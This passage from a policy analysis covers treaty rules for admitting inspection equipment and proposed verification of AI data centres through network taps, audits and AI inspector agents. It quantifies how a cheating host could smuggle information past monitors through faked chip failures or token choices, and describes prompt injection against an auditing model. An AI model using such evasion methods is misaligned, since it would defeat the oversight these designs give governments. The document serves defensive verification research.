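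Admission has been quick for new models of a type already on the list. The secretariat notifies states of the model, which usually becomes "legally deployable" about a month later. The OPCW's *Information for Familiarisation Purposes for National Authorities of States Parties* (2016) records that the secretariat announced a GoPro camera on June 13, 2013, and could use it from July 14. The list already included portable camcorders, so the Conference didn't have to vote on the camera.

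New types of equipment can take far longer to approve. The OPCW's *List of New Inspection Equipment and Revised Specifications for Approved Inspection Equipment* (1998) proposed changes based on experience from inspections, 17 months after the Conference adopted its first list in May 1997. In April 1999 the secretariat submitted several more items, including duct tape for sealing protective suits, a miner's lamp and a sun hat. The Conference approved them in November 2010, more than eleven years later.

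The 2010 decision doesn't explain the delay, but duct tape almost certainly didn't raise a difficult technical question. The contrast with the GoPro suggests that negotiators should list functions instead of products and define them broadly enough to cover later models. But a very broad description such as "portable camcorder" might also cover a camera with a wireless transmitter, which the host would want to examine separately.

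### Approval before a treaty is in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and still isn't in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and 35 had ratified it by August 2025, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). The CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna that prepares for the treaty and provisionally runs its monitoring network, calls a station "certified" once it meets the technical specifications and performance criteria. This kind of certification again differs from a host's private check.

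The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that the organisation had approved 293 of the 321 planned stations by the end of 2025. The stations detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. Twenty-two stations helped locate the first, in 2006, and 189 helped locate the sixth, in 2017. The area in which the explosion probably lay shrank from 880 square kilometres for the first test to 109 for the sixth, partly because the sixth explosion was much larger.

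The treaty's inspection equipment has no such legal status. The treaty's Protocol (CTBTO edition, 2023) requires the Conference of member states to approve an equipment list at its first session. A host will then have to admit any listed equipment that fits the inspection's mandate and that the secretariat has calibrated, sealed and documented. But the Conference cannot meet until the treaty is in force. Fifteen years after the treaty opened for signature, experts were still discussing what to list for an inspection's first phase, according to the CTBTO's *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-19* (2011). The organisation has meanwhile tried out equipment in large exercises in Kazakhstan and Jordan, and it scheduled a third for Namibia in 2026.

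The difference arises partly because inspection equipment is more politically sensitive. A seismic station detects distant explosions, while inspectors would carry their instruments across a suspected test site. The legal arrangements also differ, since the signatories told an existing organisation to build and provisionally operate the stations but left the decision on inspection equipment to a body that doesn't yet exist. An agreement that fixes its tests early therefore needs a body that can apply them from the day it is signed.

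A state can admit equipment without having to accept every conclusion drawn from it. The test ban treaty's data centre processes the signals and publishes lists of events, but the Protocol leaves the final judgement on each event to the member states. A similar rule could make automatic admission easier to accept, because a government could agree to use a device without agreeing to treat every adverse result as proof of a violation.

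### Should passing the tests be enough?

Under fully automatic admission, both parties would have to admit any device that met the published criteria, without a further vote. This would speed up admission, particularly where technology changes faster than a conference can meet. It would also leave less room for bargaining, because no state could withhold its signature for a device to gain an advantage in an unrelated dispute.

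Builders would benefit too. A laboratory that knows the pass marks can tell when its work is finished, and a government can justify paying for it. Without such a promise, engineers can spend years on a device and then learn that the other party wants something different, or that there is no agreement under which to use it, as happened to the AVNG's builders.

Negotiators may also write the tests too early. For example, the original Open Skies test required film, so no digital camera could have passed it. Worse, a new device might pass an old test despite a weakness that the negotiators couldn't have imagined, and the parties would then be obliged to admit it.

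Hidden functions make this more likely. A purely numerical pass mark would force the inspector to accept the detector with the ten-press switch. Having a hostile team attack the detector as well would help, but someone would then have to judge whether the team had enough time and its attack was realistic. Admission can't be completely automatic if the most important tests require judgement.

Under automatic admission, governments would also lose the veto that protects them against dangers they failed to foresee. Some might refuse to sign on those terms, or insist on criteria so strict that no device could pass. A state that came to distrust an admitted device might even leave the treaty, because it would have no lesser way to object.

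These objections are strongest for tests that depend on expert judgement. For a measurable requirement, such as an error rate or a time limit, a party that has agreed on the method and the pass mark has little reason to keep a right to reject the result. It still needs a way to object to problems the measurements don't cover.

### Admission unless a party objects

A compromise is to admit a device that has passed its tests unless a party objects by a deadline. The chemical weapons and test ban treaties have a similar rule for proposed inspectors, who are treated as accepted unless a state rejects them in writing within 30 days. The state needn't give a reason, but its objection applies only on territory it controls. Once notified of an inspection, it may not ask for anyone to be removed from the team.

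For equipment, the agreement could go further and require any objection to be technical. The objecting party would have to name the criterion the device failed, or demonstrate a leak or a false reading. The parties would then repeat the disputed test together once, and the result would be final.

In the Tu-214 case, this rule would have changed the timing very little. With a 14-day deadline starting on September 11, the aircraft would have been admitted on September 25, the day after the United States actually signed. With a seven-day deadline, the date would have been September 18. More importantly, Washington would have had to name a fault by the deadline or lose its right to block the aircraft.

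The rule works less well against hidden functions. If specialists need 60 days to take a chip apart, a party that doctored the chip could escape detection under a 30-day deadline. The deadline should therefore start only when the inspector has its copies and all the documents, and should last as long as the agreed examinations take. A party must also be able to reopen the question if it finds new evidence.

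A host that explains its objection to a piece of equipment may give away the secret it wants to protect. Suppose it discovers that a detector's radio emissions reveal the shape of a particular warhead component. It could try to demonstrate the leak with an unclassified object instead, but a suitable object may not exist.

Negotiators could let each party refuse a few devices without explanation, perhaps one every two years. American courts have similarly let each side in a trial dismiss a few jurors without giving a reason. A government with one such refusal would have an incentive to save it for a serious worry. But the government could also use its refusal to block the one device that would catch it cheating, so an older approved device should remain available whenever a party refuses a new one.

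Majority voting would have solved the Tu-214 problem immediately, since 22 of 23 participants agreed. It would not help two rivals with one vote each, because any disagreement would end in deadlock. They could ask a neutral laboratory to repeat a disputed test, but they would first have to find one they both trusted.

### Upgrades, complaints and withdrawal

The Open Skies Treaty, as published by the Government of Canada, covers changes to equipment after admission in Article IV, paragraphs 12 to 14. Under paragraph 12, the owner of an aircraft may add, remove or replace a sensor, but must give all the other members 90 days' notice, even for a simple replacement. The owner must also repeat the joint approval procedure before flying with a new sensor.

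The treaty requires only one aircraft of each type to pass, provided the others carry an identical set of sensors. This saves a great deal of testing, but it works only if someone can establish that two sets are identical. The parties can compare cryptographic hashes to check software, but they still have to take samples apart to check chips.

The test ban organisation uses a less rigid rule for its stations. It reviews a station's approval after a change that significantly affects the station's response, its detection capability, or the availability or quality of its data. In 2025 it worked on 62 replacement or renovation projects at approved facilities, so fully reapproving a station after every replaced cable would have been a heavy burden. The rule's weakness is the word "significantly", because a cheating host would describe its modification as routine maintenance. The parties would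 therefore need a list of changes that always trigger a review.

The organisation also changes its software in stages. After checking the newest version of one station program, it has been installing it only on newly deployed computers. In 2025, after an expert group reviewed six presentations on the plan, a working group of the member states approved a machine-learning program, NET-VISA, as the starting point for analysing events. Human analysts still work on the program's results before the organisation publishes its reviewed list. Approving changes to an AI model raises further questions, but keeping a human check after the changed step is a sensible precaution with any software.

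Under paragraph 13, if a state thinks that a sensor no longer matches the one that passed, it notifies all the other members. The aircraft's owner must make sure that the sensor does match, if necessary by repairing, adjusting or replacing it. On request, the owner must also prove this with a demonstration flight the next time the aircraft is used, and other worried states may send observers. If doubts remain, paragraph 14 lets the members refer the matter to the Consultative Commission.

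A disagreement before approval keeps the aircraft on the ground, but nothing in paragraphs 13 and 14 grounds an approved aircraft while the members argue about it. This stops a state from using complaints to keep approved equipment out of use. It also means that a device that really has changed could stay in use for some time.

An owner can withdraw a type of aircraft by giving 90 days' notice under Article V. Paragraphs 12 to 14 give the other members no comparable power to cancel an approval and set no deadline for the Commission to act. More seriously, a complaint under paragraph 13 must allege that the sensor differs from the one that passed, so a state that thinks the sensor is unchanged but the original test was inadequate has no remedy there.

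### When the original approval was wrong

HAWK, a method of creating digital signatures, shows how that can happen. A digital signature lets a recipient check who sent the data and whether anyone has altered them, and monitoring equipment can use one to protect its readings on the way to the inspector. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist attacks by quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review.

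In July 2026 an AI model working with one researcher found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, which nobody had yet deployed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the effort at 60 hours and the cost at about $100,000. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

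Suppose a treaty had listed HAWK as an approved method and a monitoring device had used it correctly. The device would have passed every check for changes, with the right hash and no altered chip, but it would no longer have provided the protection the parties thought they had approved.

HAWK is also somewhat encouraging, because outsiders found the weakness before anyone depended on the method. But its designers could withdraw it without a rival government's permission. If both parties to a treaty had to agree to suspend a device, the party that benefited from the weakness could refuse. That party might also have found the weakness first and said nothing.

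The search that defeated HAWK would have cost less than a thousandth of the test ban organisation's 2025 budget of about $139 million, so parties can afford to repeat such attacks regularly. Two years of review before admission can't replace repeated attacks, because the reviewers can't use tools that don't exist yet.

### What a review clause must contain

The clause should give every approval an expiry date, after which a new hostile team must test the device with current tools. It should also require an earlier review after any listed change to the device, any demonstrated attack, or the discovery of a weakness in a component or method that the device uses. The review must cover the test as well as the device, because the device could still pass a test that the parties no longer trust.

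Either party must be able to start a review alone, but it should have to present evidence that the other can check, ideally a demonstration on a spare copy. If the party can't disclose its evidence, it could use one of its unexplained refusals.

The parties also have to decide what happens during the review. If there is evidence of a leak, the host should be able to suspend the device at once, because it can't take back a secret. If there is evidence of false readings, measurements could continue, but the parties should treat the results as provisional and keep the inspected items intact. Each case needs a deadline, for instance 60 days, and a fixed outcome if the parties still disagree by then. They should then withdraw the device if both sides have reproduced a successful attack, and return it to use if nobody could reproduce the reported problem.

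The fallback should be an approved device of a different design, since a spare copy would have the same fault. Without a fallback, suspending a detector would also suspend the inspections, and a host that wanted to avoid them would have a reason to keep finding leaks.

Finally, the clause has to cover measurements the device has already made. If someone discovers a weakness three years after admission, every green light from those years is in doubt unless the parties can show when the weakness became usable. The parties should keep sealed copies of the device and, where possible, some of the inspected items, so that they can repeat the measurements. Once a warhead has been dismantled and its plutonium melted down, nobody can measure it again. The interval between reviews should therefore depend partly on how quickly the host destroys what the inspector has measured.

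## Criteria for equipment that monitors AI data centres

An agreement on AI could borrow the admission rules and review clauses of older treaties with few changes, but it would need new tests. A detector can measure a warhead's radiation from outside the container, but a server running a forbidden training job looks much the same from the outside as one answering customers' questions. The inspector therefore needs evidence of the computers' inputs and outputs.

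Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) gives three examples of claims that a host might have to prove: that certain computers only run finished models and do no training, that they run a particular model which has passed agreed safety tests, and that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that is building some of this equipment, wants governments and companies to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim.

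A host could also prove all its claims and still run work it hasn't declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the RAND research institute, therefore separates the accuracy of a host's declarations from their completeness. Completeness means that the declared computers do no undeclared work and that the host has no undeclared computers. Equipment inside a declared data centre can help check for undeclared work, but not for undeclared computers. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a proposed US-Chinese agreement called Plan A, say that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare. The remaining 1% could still matter, since 1% of ten million chips is 100,000.

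### Inside the chip or on the cable

Some designers want to build the rules into the AI chips. In flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) designs, a secure processor sealed in with the AI chip would monitor the chip's work and block any job that broke an agreed rule. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, April 2026) still listed on-chip monitors among proposed solutions.

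Trusted execution environments, which are already on sale, are protected areas of a processor that run a program out of reach of the machine's owner and sign a report of what they are running. The signature can be trusted only if the key stored in the chip stays secret. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that somebody with physical access may be able to extract such keys, and a host has physical access to all its chips. They propose recognising each chip by its physical peculiarities instead, which worked for up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests.

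A network tap copies the data passing through a cable for recording or checking, without modifying the AI chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a study led from Oxford University, describes "digital perimeters" that record commitments to all the traffic of a group of computers. Stock exchanges already use taps to keep evidence of trades, and the Frankfurt exchange installed 60 of them.

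| Design | What it can monitor | What both parties must trust | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules built into chips | The computation itself | The chip's design and the factory that made it | Proposals that require new hardware |
| Signed reports | The program a processor has loaded | The chip's maker and the secrecy of its key | On sale, but made for commercial customers |
| Network taps | Data entering and leaving the computers | Simple optical parts and the guarding of the building | Components on sale, pilots under construction |

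Baker and colleagues conclude that states could "eventually" verify compliance by six largely independent approaches. One uses security features in AI chips, and two use separate devices attached to the chips. If the approaches are independent, a host would have to defeat all of those in use at the same time to hide a violation.

### Following one request through the system

The most detailed plan for taps is Cankaya's, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He published it as a draft to attract corrections. He assumes that both parties are states with the best hackers in the world, and that each would cheat if it could do so unnoticed.

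Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The tap records the exchange without recognising it as one:

1. The request enters a group of servers through a tapped cable, and the answer leaves the same way, mixed with all the other traffic.
2. The tap divides the traffic into blocks and calculates a cryptographic hash of each. It doesn't interpret the contents.
3. The hashes travel along an optical fibre to the inspector, and the host receives an identical copy. Each party notes the time of arrival itself, because a timestamp from the tap could hide a message in its last digits.
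4. The host recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
5. The host keeps the original data and writes a list of which hashes belong to which job.

The inspector now holds hashes that reveal nothing about the contract but commit the host to one version of events. The audit can take place days or years later:

1. The inspector picks some hashes at random and sends the choice over a one-way link to a guarded set of computers inside the data centre.
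2. The host supplies the original data for those hashes, together with the model and the software settings it used.
3. The host's computers and the inspector's each reassemble the data and check them against the hashes.
4. Each set of computers runs the job again and compares the result with the recorded answer.
5. Each then checks whether the job obeyed the rules, in some cases with the help of an AI model.
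6. The computers compare verdicts. If they agree, the result goes to both parties, and if they disagree, nothing leaves.

Cankaya recommends at least three sets of computers that, where possible, share no suppliers or software, with the third set trusted by a neutral party. When a job passes, the inspector would normally learn only which hashes the computers had checked.

Re-running a large AI model requires fast chips that neither party can fully examine. Cankaya therefore puts a small, simple computer in charge of them. This computer sends the chips the inputs but not the answer that the host claims to have obtained, then compares that answer with the one the chips produce. A rigged chip can't fake a match with an answer it hasn't received. But the host supplies the inputs and could hide the answer in them, so the tests should include attempts to do this.

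The two answers also have to match exactly, which is difficult because computers round after each step, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 when it adds from left to right, but 1,010 when it adds the two fours first. AI chips add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the software and on how many requests they process together. Cankaya would require the host to log those details so that the auditing computers can add in the same order.

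### How each party sees what the other receives

The host has no reason to trust the inspector's tap, which sits in the host's building, handles the host's customer data and has a cable leading to a rival state. An optical splitter makes this tolerable by letting the host read every bit that the tap sends. In the simplest kind, the maker fuses the glass cores of two fibres so that part of the light continues along each, and the host connects one branch to its own computer.

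Light can carry hidden information in addition to the intended bits, for instance through tiny changes in its wavelength or timing. The host therefore adds a gateway that blocks this hidden information by turning the incoming light into electrical signals and sending out new light on a fixed schedule.

The host's gateway could alter the hashes, so a second splitter, placed after the gateway, sends a copy back to the inspector's tap, which compares the copy with the hashes it sent. Each party can then detect interference by the other without opening the other's electronics. They need to jointly inspect only the splitters, the one-way optical parts and the enclosures, none of which contain any logic. If examining a part under a microscope isn't enough, they can swap it at short notice and take the old one to a laboratory.

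The same principle works for random numbers. Computers normally fill some fields in network traffic at random, and a host could hide a secret message in them instead. Cankaya and colleagues propose overwriting these fields with numbers that neither party controls. Each party commits to a number before either reveals its own, and a circuit combines the two, giving a 1 wherever they differ. If the host chose 0110 and the inspector 1011, the result would be 1101. Neither can steer the result, because neither knows the other's number when it commits to its own.

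This eases the problem of the last look for the host, which checks the tap's output continuously and doesn't have to rely on an examination that may be out of date. The inspector still has the problem, because its tap spends years in the host's building. If the host tampered with the tap so that it skipped some traffic, the inspector could hardly count on the host's own check of the hashes to reveal it. Cankaya relies on cameras, guards and random inspections to protect against tampering, and suggests building each tap from several simple devices that come from different suppliers and check one another.

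### The case for trusted chips

Cankaya wants researchers to give very low priority to developing AI chips and general-purpose processors that two rival states could both trust. He argues that hidden changes to chips are too hard to rule out, and that three decades of work on warhead measurement produced no complex electronics that both sides accepted. New AI chips also take years to reach data centres, but he wants equipment that the parties could install within weeks or months.

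*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) explains that chips in the same rack increasingly exchange data over copper, which a passive splitter can't tap. A copper tap would require help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters, and production couldn't start for at least a year. Google links more than 9,000 of its AI chips into a single unit. A whole training run could take place inside such a unit without sending data through a tap placed between units.

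A tap at the edge of the building would still record any attempt to send the finished model out. But it would not show the training itself, and a host that could use the model on site might not need to send it out. A monitor inside the chip observes the computation directly, wherever the data go.

The tap design also relies more on trusted chips than its title suggests. The two parties don't have to trust the same chip, but each must make and assemble its own, because Cankaya treats any foreign processor as untrustworthy even after inspection. The United States and China could probably do this for simple devices, but a smaller member of the agreement would have to trust someone else's chips.

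Cankaya's position is stronger for a first agreement covering existing machines, because research cannot add monitors to chips that have already been made. For large training runs on later hardware, it seems unwise to rule out chips with built-in monitors. Cankaya himself describes trusted chips and observed taps as compatible in his paper on taps, and acceptance criteria could allow either if they specify the result rather than the method.

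### How much can leak

The tap has to limit leaks in two directions. A cheating host may try to get the results of hidden work past it, and a cheating inspector may try to learn secrets from the host's data. Neither leak can realistically be reduced to zero, so the parties need to set a maximum for each.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much information a host could smuggle out of a data centre with 200,000 AI chips. One method is to fake breakdowns. AI chips fail about once in 50,000 hours of use, so the inspector should expect about 96 failures a day. If an answer can be up to 8,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a language model produces), the host can choose the token at which to break off. That choice carries log₂(8,000), or about 13, bits, so all 96 failures together would carry about 1,250 bits a day. A one-terabyte model would take more than 17 million years to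 send at that rate, but a short message, such as the answer to a military question, would easily fit into one day's failures.

The words of the answers are a much larger leak. A language model picks each token partly at random, so a host can use the choice to encode a message. Re-running the job with the same random numbers exposes most of this, but the auditing computers have to tolerate small rounding differences, which leaves room to hide about 0.1 bits per token. At 2,000 tokens per second from each of 200,000 chips, that comes to 40 million bits per second, enough to send the same model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is fully occupied and the host controls every answer. Exact re-runs would eliminate this leak, and Cankaya and colleagues cite software that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in April 2026 as evidence that such re-runs are practical at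 scale.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* makes this leak the main thing to measure. The better a permitted computation predicts each token, the less other information the token can carry. The design lets negotiators set the pass mark in unexplained bits, and it doesn't require hardware that both parties trust.

The budget for leaks to the inspector should be much smaller, because the auditing computers handle model weights and customer data. Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter. The inspector's computer could leak information by deliberately causing a disagreement so that no result appears. Cankaya counts each such fault as one bit and wants the parties to agree on how many to tolerate.

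One bit per fault is probably too low. If the inspector's computer can choose which of a million checks to disrupt, that choice carries log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, just as a host's faked breakdown carries 13. A criterion for leakage per fault has to include what the inspector learns from the fault's timing and location.

### Prototypes and joint research

Nobody has yet reported a test of the complete system. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. They point to separate devices that already work at such speeds, and expect a demonstration tap to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team. Most of these estimates come from Cankaya and people who work with him, so somebody less invested in the design needs to check them.

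Amodo is building a pilot that combines taps with re-running jobs on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. When it described the work in 2026, it had not published any results. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed, reports how Amodo itself graded the 17 pieces of engineering its approach needs. Amodo listed four as active, six as not started, seven as not on track and one as uncertain, which adds up to 18 rather than 17.

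A related tool, the memory wipe, is meant to show that a host has no hidden model or data left on its machines. The host fills the memory with numbers that take a long time to calculate. The inspector then asks for a random selection of them, with a deadline too short for recalculating them. If the host answers correctly, the numbers must have filled the memory. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates from tests on H200 hardware that wiping one tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system would take 43 minutes without its disks and could take more than 24 hours with them. Up to about a gigabyte might remain unwiped.

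Amodo corrected an earlier version of these results that had left out part of the security requirement. If the criteria set a pass mark only for speed, equipment that omitted part of the security requirement would have an advantage.

The startup Lucid Computing is running a more adversarial test on racks of H100 servers. According to Amodo Design, a government-funded hostile team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is close to what Johnston and Warner recommended for nuclear equipment. A rival state would presumably also want its own team.

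Shih and colleagues say that finding arrangements the United States and China can both accept will take more research and testing, involving public authorities and industry. A shared tap would be a sensible first project because the hardware is cheap and engineers could test it on public data and an open-weight model, so neither side would have to bring any secrets.

### Draft criteria for a network tap

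Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* defines the tap's main duty as sending hashes to the inspector "and nothing else", which applies Brotz's rule for treaty equipment to a cable. The draft criteria below are based on that duty and the figures in Cankaya's papers. The pass marks for correct hashes and false alarms are calculated by dividing three by the error rate, which is one in a million and one in 10,000 respectively. "Testable now" means that the parties could run the test with existing methods as soon as they had a prototype.

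| Criterion | Draft pass mark | Test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hashes | No error in three million blocks | Both parties hash the same traffic and compare | Testable now |
| Permitted output | Only hashes of fixed length, at fixed times | Compare every bit at both splitters, with normal, random and faulty traffic | Testable now |
| Hidden signals in light, radio waves or power lines | An agreed number of bits per second | A hostile team tries to send a message past the tap | Testable after research |
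| Unexplained output from the host | An agreed number of bits per day | Testers plant messages in ordinary answers | Testable after research |
| Leakage to the inspector per fault | An agreed number of bits, counting the choice of fault | Testers cause faults and work out what the inspector could learn | Testable after research |
| Size of the leakage budgets | One limit for each direction | None | Political choice |
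| False alarms | No alarm in 30,000 checks of honest jobs | Re-run a realistic mix of jobs | Testable after research |
| Cost | Below 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1% | Price a complete installation | Political choice |
| Installation time | Months at most, for example 90 days per site | A timed trial in a working data centre | Testable after research |

Testing whether a tap produces correct hashes is much easier than testing a warhead detector. Three million trials would take a detector some 340 years, but a tap on a link carrying ten billion bits per second can complete that many in 40 minutes if each hash covers a megabyte. Random traffic would not reveal a hidden switch, but the host continues to check every hash after admission, so it would detect the first use of any switch that made the tap send something extra.

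The cost limit is a political choice because it depends on what governments and companies will accept. Taps at the edge of a data centre should easily meet the 1% target. Cankaya calculates that parts for these taps at a 200,000-chip data centre would cost about $885,000 even if traffic were 100 times heavier than he expects, which is around 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that one such data centre cost. Taps on the links between AI chips would add another 0.2% to 1.5%, which could exceed the target. These figures leave out guards, shielding, data storage and the auditing computers, so a fair test would have to include their cost. Rodriguez and Cox cite Plan A's estimate that the initial hardware for the whole agreement would cost single-digit billions of dollars.

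A bench test can't measure installation time. Cankaya's open questions include how to install the taps securely and how to power them, and either problem could add months.

### A hundred alarms a day

Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day. At a million checks a day, a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 produces 100 alarms daily from a host that has done nothing wrong. If each alarm takes one expert a full day to resolve, the agreement needs 100 experts for a single host.

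Repeating every failed check before reporting it, as with a warhead detector's red lamp, would cut false alarms from 100 a day to one every 100 days if the errors were independent. But some errors will repeat, such as those of a program that always misjudges a certain kind of job. If a tenth of the false alarms come from repeating errors, ten a day will remain.

The parties could also make fewer checks. The chance of catching at least one violation is

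P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the share of jobs that break the rules and n is the number of checks, assuming that a check never misses a violation. With 3,000 checks, the inspector has a 95% chance of catching a host that breaks the rules in 0.1% of its jobs, however many jobs there are. At one false alarm in 10,000, those 3,000 checks would produce about two false alarms a week.

Even at the 0.1% limit, a host could misuse 17 million requests a day in a large fleet, which Cankaya assumes handles 17 billion. A clean result from a million checks would lower that number to about 51,000, but with 100 false alarms a day, no result would be clean. The false alarm rate therefore limits how small a violation the inspector can rule out, and extra checks are of little use until the parties reduce it.

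Frequent false alarms also make it easier for the inspector's computer to leak secrets unnoticed. If 100 false alarms in a million daily checks seem normal, the computer could encode almost 1,500 bits a day in their positions, enough for five 256-bit encryption keys. Reporting one verdict for a whole day's checks would cut this to one bit, but a single false alarm would then make that day's verdict wrong, so the parties would have to fix the repeatable errors first.

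### Telling faults from cheating

A check can fail because of an error that looks the same as an attempt to cheat. Cankaya's examples are a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory and a program that misjudges an unusual case. If the parties excuse every mismatch as a fault, the host can cheat and blame the equipment, but the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every mismatch as a violation. Cankaya wants a procedure that reveals progressively more information until it establishes either error or malice, but he doesn't specify its design.

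His plan distinguishes three outcomes. If the host can't produce the data behind a hash, or produces data that don't match it, the host has failed the check outright. If a re-run gives a different answer, the host may have lied, but it may also have logged the wrong settings or had a technical problem. If the auditing computers get different results from one another, any of them could be at fault.

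The first outcome, missing data, can be innocent, because a broken disk can also destroy records. The criteria should therefore require at least two copies of every record, stored separately. It is then reasonable to hold the host responsible for missing data, because nobody else controls the copies. For the other two outcomes, the procedure needs a deadline for each step. It could start by repeating the check on spare machines, then use more of the host's logs without showing them to the inspector, and only then send technicians to remove the suspect part.

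Counting faults over a long period also helps. With 96 breakdowns expected a day, ordinary variation is about ten either way, so ten faked breakdowns would not stand out in a single day's count. Over 30 days, the expected total is 2,880 and the variation is only about 54, so 300 faked breakdowns would be obvious. This works only if the parties know the normal rate. The figure of one failure in 50,000 hours comes from a training run by Meta. Cankaya and colleagues found no equivalent for machines that serve customers, so the parties would have to measure that rate in a trial period first.

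Checks can deter a host that wants to stay hidden without catching every violation. Cankaya uses the rule that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss from being caught, is greater than the expected gain. If a host breaks the rules in 0.1% of its jobs, 1,000 checks in a day have a 63% chance of catching it, so the loss has to be at least 1.6 times the gain. With 100 checks, the chance falls to 9.5% and the loss has to be more than ten times the gain.

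If the host can pass off half of its detected violations as faults, the 63% chance falls to roughly 39%, and the penalty must rise to about 2.6 times the gain. A good procedure for investigating faults can therefore deter as much cheating as a large number of extra checks. The gain may be very large if a state believes that a secret model would give it a decisive military advantage. Engineers can raise the chance of detection, but only governments can set the penalty. If an agreement leaves the penalty open, the inspector cannot know how many checks are enough.

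## Criteria for verification tools that are AI models

Re-running a recorded job can confirm that a particular model gave a particular answer, but it can't show whether the job was allowed. Suppose an agreement bans covert influence campaigns, and the records show that a customer asked for 500 social media posts about a foreign country's new trade law. Someone has to read the posts and judge whether they are covert propaganda or the open campaign of an exporters' association.

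A human inspector could read the host's records, but would remember the host's secrets after leaving. An AI model could read the same records inside the host's building and report only a verdict, and the host could then erase the model. The model could also keep up with a system that screens millions of jobs a day.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "trusted capable model environment" built on this idea. The parties agree on a model, its instructions, the inputs it may read and the answers it may give. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data insecurely, and the company wants to protect its business secrets. The model reads the company's code and database but can output only YES or NO.

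The proposal sets three conditions. The model must keep nothing from one use to the next. Information may enter and leave only along agreed paths, and the parties must be able to verify this. The model must also be competent and trustworthy.

The conditions on memory and information paths are engineering problems that nobody has fully solved. For example, Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips aren't guaranteed to erase all their data, so operators need precautions such as turning the power off and on. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a later design that runs models inside trusted execution environments, which depend on keys that a host with physical access may be able to extract.

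Shumailov and colleagues assume that somebody has already vetted the model for trustworthiness and found it free of known backdoors, meaning hidden functions that a secret trigger switches on. Between rival states, most of the difficulty of trusting a model lies in that vetting.

### Inspector agents

Cankaya calls such models inspector agents. In his architecture, they work on the guarded computers that re-run sampled jobs. He doesn't specify which models to use or what rules they should apply. The host keeps the original records, so a better model can reread them years later, and a cheating host has to fool future models as well as current ones. Warhead measurements can't be rechecked this way because the detector erases its data after each one.

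Cankaya cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li, who gave readings of power use, memory, clock speed and temperature from AI hardware to Anthropic's model Claude. Claude used them to classify the work as training or ordinary use and to estimate the size of the model involved. It also returned a confidence level and the signals behind its classification. A treaty version would probably have to suppress both, since they could reveal secrets.

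*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype that reads a private collection of files and answers an inspector's questions only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Rowstron tested it on the published code of 21 computer science papers. When he gave the inspector's side a randomly chosen wrong paper, the system correctly found in all 21 cases that the code did not implement that paper.

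This was an easy test, because a random paper usually describes a completely different program. Better evidence came by accident during development, when a draft of Rowstron's own paper described limits on the number of questions. He hadn't yet programmed these limits, and the system reported that they were missing. Answers to broader questions, such as whether code was of production quality, were less stable. On three such questions, 18 of the 63 answers changed when the right paper was replaced with a wrong one, although the code was the same.

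Either party can attack a verification tool that is an AI model. The host can hide instructions in the files the model audits, such as a comment telling it to ignore errors. Rowstron's design can't prevent this attack, called prompt injection, but it requires the host to sign hashes of all its files before the audit, so an attack leaves permanent evidence. That may deter a company that a court can order to open its files. Rival states have no such court, so the inspector would need the right to have other models search the same files later.

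The inspector can use its questions to extract secrets, for instance by asking whether the first bit of a secret key is 1. Rowstron limits each session to 40 questions. Each answer is one of four words and carries at most log₂(4) = 2 bits, so a session can leak at most 80 bits. He considers this too little to reconstruct a 256-bit key, but four sessions could leak up to 320 bits. The host therefore has to count questions across sessions, as it counts measurements of a warhead. Shumailov and colleagues' fixed instructions are safer because the inspector can't adapt each question to the previous answer.

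Rowstron's prototype only imitated a secure processor, and it sent file contents to a commercial model over the internet. No treaty host would accept that, so a real tool would have to run entirely inside the facility.

### What carries over from other equipment

Some of the tests for detectors and network taps work well on a model, but those that look inside a device mostly don't.

| Test | Does it work on a model? | Reason |
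|---|---|---|
| Cases with known answers | Partly | The model may recognise the test |
| Comparison with a trusted copy | Yes | A hash shows any change to the file |
| Comparison of each design stage with the one before | Hardly | Training produces the weights, and nobody writes a readable design first |
| Taking samples apart | Hardly | Anyone with the file can see every number, but nobody can work out everything the numbers do |
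| Random choice between copies | Only for the computers | Copies of a file are identical |
| Attack by a hostile team | Yes | The team can try many inputs quickly and cheaply |
| Tests for leaks | Yes | A simple filter can restrict the output to one word |

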